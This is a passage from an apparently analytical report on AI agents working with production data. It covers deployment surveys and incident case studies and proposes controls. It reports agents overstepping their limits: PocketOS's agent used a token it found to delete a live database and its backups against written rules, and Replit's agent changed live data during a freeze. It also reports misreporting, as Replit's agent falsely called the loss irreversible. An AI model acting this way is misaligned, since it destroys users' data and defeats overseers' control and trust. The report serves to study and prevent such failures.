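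Another Codex agent tests updates to the platform's open-source software and releases them without human involvement. It had run for three to four months without an incident, but ByteByteGo doesn't report how many releases that covers. If there were 50, zero incidents would still be consistent with a true failure rate of up to about 6%.

In another failure on the platform, Tang said, a user's AI-written job brought down a cluster of servers. When asked about it, the user said they didn't know how the software worked and wanted help fixing it.

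### How typical these deployments are

Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed 20 teams and surveyed the builders of 86 agents in live or pilot use. Only some of these agents work with company data as a data copilot does. Sixteen of the 20 interviewed teams had fixed their agent's sequence of steps in advance. Of the surveyed agents, 68% took at most ten steps before a person intervened. Teams also limited the damage an agent could do. One team let its agent only read the live system and write bug reports, and others tested their agents' changes in a sandbox first.

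Pan and colleagues found that people checked the output of 74% of the agents in their survey, but only 39% of teams had compared their agent with existing software or human work. These shares are rough because every question was optional, and the 74% represents about 23 of 31 responses. The researchers recruited through agent conferences, an online course and their own contacts, and kept only systems in use, so a company that tried an agent and abandoned it would not appear in the results.

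Microsoft's DECO copilots help engineers look up documents and past incidents, including for its Azure data services. *DECO* (Zhu, Demarne and colleagues, 2024) reports more than 500 monthly users and an average rating of 3.6 stars. Engineers said in interviews that a copilot saved them 10 to 20 minutes per incident, but nobody timed similar incidents handled without it.

| System | Task | Human role | Measure of success | Missing comparison |
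|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee records | Clean 240,000 records and answer questions | Reviews records that break a rule | Accuracy and response time | The old process over the same months |
| Rakuten's platform (tests only) | Answer business questions | None during the tests | 286 of 300 tests passed | An analyst on the same questions |
| OpenAI's data agent | Answer questions across 90,000 datasets | Asks, interrupts and checks | Estimated hours saved | The same questions without the agent |
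| Microsoft's DECO | Find information about incidents | Decides what to do about the incident | Ratings and interviews | Similar incidents without a copilot |

### How PocketOS lost its database

PocketOS makes software that car rental companies use to manage reservations, payments and vehicles. On Friday 24 April 2026, a coding agent, Cursor with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, deleted PocketOS's live database. Most of the details come from *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, which the founder, Jer Crane, published the next day, before he got the data back.

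The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing, when it ran into a credential mismatch. It tried to fix this by deleting a storage volume, although nobody had asked it to delete anything. It searched for a token that would allow the deletion and found one in an unrelated file. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses, but it could also delete volumes. The agent sent one request to Railway, the hosting company, which deleted the volume in nine seconds without asking for confirmation. The volume held the live database, and deleting it also deleted the backups.

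| Step | Control that would have stopped it | Who could have added it |
|---|---|---|
| The agent could read files unrelated to its staging task | A sandbox that contains only the task's files | PocketOS |
| It met a credential mismatch and improvised a fix | An orchestrator that pauses the job when a login fails | Cursor or PocketOS |
| It found a token in a file | A store for credentials that the agent can't read | PocketOS |
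| The token could delete live data | A token limited to the staging environment | PocketOS, with clearer choices from Railway |
| One request deleted the volume | Confirmation by a person outside the agent's control, or delayed deletion | Railway |
| The backups disappeared too | Backups in a separate account | PocketOS |

The last control would only have shortened the outage, but any of the others could have saved the live database. PocketOS had written rules against running destructive commands unless the user requested them, but the agent ignored those rules.

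An ordinary approval request might not have helped much. It would have shown a web request containing the word `volumeDelete` and an ID beginning with 3d2c42fb, but not that the volume held live data. Someone who believed the agent was working in staging could easily have approved it.

Crane wrote that every Railway token has full power. Abdelwahab, who works for Railway, says that customers could already limit a token to one project or environment, but that the easiest way to create a token gave it the broadest access. Crane still has a point, because Abdelwahab mentions detailed permissions only for tokens that outside apps use. A token limited to the live project might therefore still have been able to delete that project's database.

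Crane alerted Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, within ten minutes, but more than 30 hours later Railway still couldn't tell Crane whether it could recover the data. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup. Customers were arriving on Saturday to collect cars, but the rental companies had no record of their bookings. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct the bookings from payments, calendars and emails.

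Railway recovered the data on Sunday. The recovery took 30 minutes once Cooper and Crane were in direct contact, according to Leib (2026) in *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* gives a figure of two days, measured from the deletion to the recovery. Most of the delay apparently came from establishing that recovery was possible and reaching the right person.

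Railway's 48-hour delay on volume deletions now covers requests from software. *Undoable volume deletes* (Railway, 2026) gives an agent's deletion of a production database as the reason, but the same kind of request had already caused a loss on 13 April. In *Postgress volume lost* (antjanlaban, 2026), a customer reports deleting the wrong volume with such a request and asks for help. The customer doesn't mention an AI agent. A Railway employee replied that the deletion was permanent, and Railway's software later marked the thread as "solved" because nobody had posted in it recently.

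News reports also repeated the agent's "confession", a list of the rules it had broken. This list is weak evidence of why the agent acted as it did. The agent wrote it after Crane asked for an explanation, and a language model can produce a plausible explanation whether or not it matches what led to the action.

### Replit, DataTalks.Club and later cases

In an earlier case, in July 2025, the AI agent on Replit, a platform for building software, wiped data on more than 1,200 executives and 1,190 companies while the investor Jason Lemkin was testing it (Fortune, 2025). The project was under a "code and action freeze", but the agent could evidently still change the live database. The agent also claimed that the deletion was irreversible, but the data was recoverable, according to HackerNoon.

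In early 2026, Alexey Grigorev lost the database behind the course platform of DataTalks.Club, a learning community. He was using Claude Code to move another website to Amazon's cloud, he explains in *How I Dropped Our Production Database and Now Pay 10% More*, published under the name alexeyondata. The agent had advised against having the two sites share infrastructure, according to Tom's Hardware's *Claude Code deletes developers' production setup, including its database and snapshots*. Because of a setup mistake on a new laptop, the software then failed to distinguish live systems from those that were safe to delete, Fortune (2026) reported.

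The software was Terraform, which creates and deletes cloud systems from a written description. Its "plan" command lists the intended changes, and its "apply" command makes them. A reader in the discussion thread *I dropped our production database and now pay 10% more for AWS* (dsr12, 2026) quotes Grigorev's admission that he let the agent run both commands instead of checking the plan himself. The agent therefore went from plan to apply without stopping at the natural point for human review.

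The command deleted two and a half years of records and the snapshots that Grigorev had counted on as backups. Amazon's support team restored the data within about a day. In Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?*, Grigorev takes responsibility and argues that limiting an agent's access matters more than trying to block every dangerous command.

Stronger models haven't ended these incidents. Antipov (2026), in *«База данных уничтожена. Виноват я»*, reports a July case in which Claude Opus 5 mistook a live database for a test one and destroyed it. Backups saved only part of the data. Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show’s entire edit weeks before release* describes an agent that had access to a production server and wiped a finished season. Both reports are second-hand, so their explanations of the cause deserve less weight than Grigorev's.

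### What the successes and failures have in common

| Case | Can someone undo the work? | What could the agent change? | Was the task clear? | Could someone check it first? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employee records | Yes, from the originals | A separate copy | Yes, for the cleaning | Partly, with fixed rules |
| OpenAI's data agent | Little to undo | A temporary test area | Often not | Only someone who knows the data |
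| OpenAI's release agent | Probably, by restoring the old version | Live software | Yes | Yes, with long automatic tests |
| PocketOS | Only with Railway's help | Everything in the account | Yes, but the agent went beyond it | Not from the volume's ID |
| Replit | Yes, despite the agent's claim | The live database | Yes, with a ban on changes | Nobody got the chance |
| DataTalks.Club | Only with Amazon's help | Both sites' live systems | Mostly | Yes, by reading the plan |

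The cases differ most clearly in what the agent could change. In all three deletions, the agent could change live data directly, while the first two systems in the table could change only a copy or a test area. OpenAI's release agent also changes live systems, so write access doesn't always lead to this kind of failure. But its updates must first pass tests that can take hours or days, whereas the request that deleted PocketOS's database went through no tests.

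Clear instructions offered little protection in two cases. Replit's agent was under a freeze, and PocketOS's agent had written rules against destructive commands. Explicit limits did reduce unauthorised actions in the tests by Yang and colleagues, so they are still worth writing down. The two cases suggest only that a company shouldn't rely on written limits when the agent can delete everything.

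The undo column also makes recovery look more reliable than it was. Grigorev and Crane both got their data back because a hosting company could recover something they couldn't. As far as the thread shows, the customer who deleted the wrong volume on 13 April did not get the data back.

This comparison favours agents that only read data. They can't delete a database, so they fail by returning a wrong number, which rarely reaches the news. OpenAI's data agent may have given many wrong answers that nobody outside the company has heard about.

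### Why these cases can't give a failure rate

Calculating a failure rate requires the number of failures and the number of jobs, and neither is public. Suppose journalists and users have reported 200 incidents. If those are half of all incidents and agents have done 10 million comparable jobs, the rate is 1 in 25,000. If they are 1% of all incidents and agents have done 1 million comparable jobs, the rate is 1 in 50, and the public record can't rule out either figure.

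Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage* lists 188 cases in which agents caused harm without an attacker. The list is useful for finding accounts to investigate, but it doesn't count the jobs that went well, so adding more incidents wouldn't show how often agents cause harm. Cyera also has a commercial interest in the subject because it sells data security software.

Incident records can also become outdated. The AI-generated summary of OECD's *AI Coding Agent Deletes PocketOS Production Database and Backups in 9 Seconds* (2026), an entry in a public incident database, lists "significant data loss" but not the recovery. A researcher who counted permanent losses from such summaries would include PocketOS but probably miss the loss on 13 April, which is in a support forum under the label "solved".

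Published successes have the opposite bias. A company is more likely to write about an agent it kept than one it abandoned, and the people who built the agent usually choose how to measure its success. People also delete the wrong database, but neither kind of account gives an error rate for people doing the same work.

The retailer can produce better evidence about its own copilot, since its orchestrator already records every job. For one quarter, it could assign 60 ordinary data requests at random, half to the copilot with its usual reviewers and half to an analyst. Someone who doesn't know who did the work would then check all 60 results. This would give a reasonable estimate of the time saved after accounting for review. The comparison of errors would be much less reliable, because even a difference between two wrong results and five could easily be due to chance. To compare error rates,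 the retailer would have to continue for several quarters or pool its results with similar companies.
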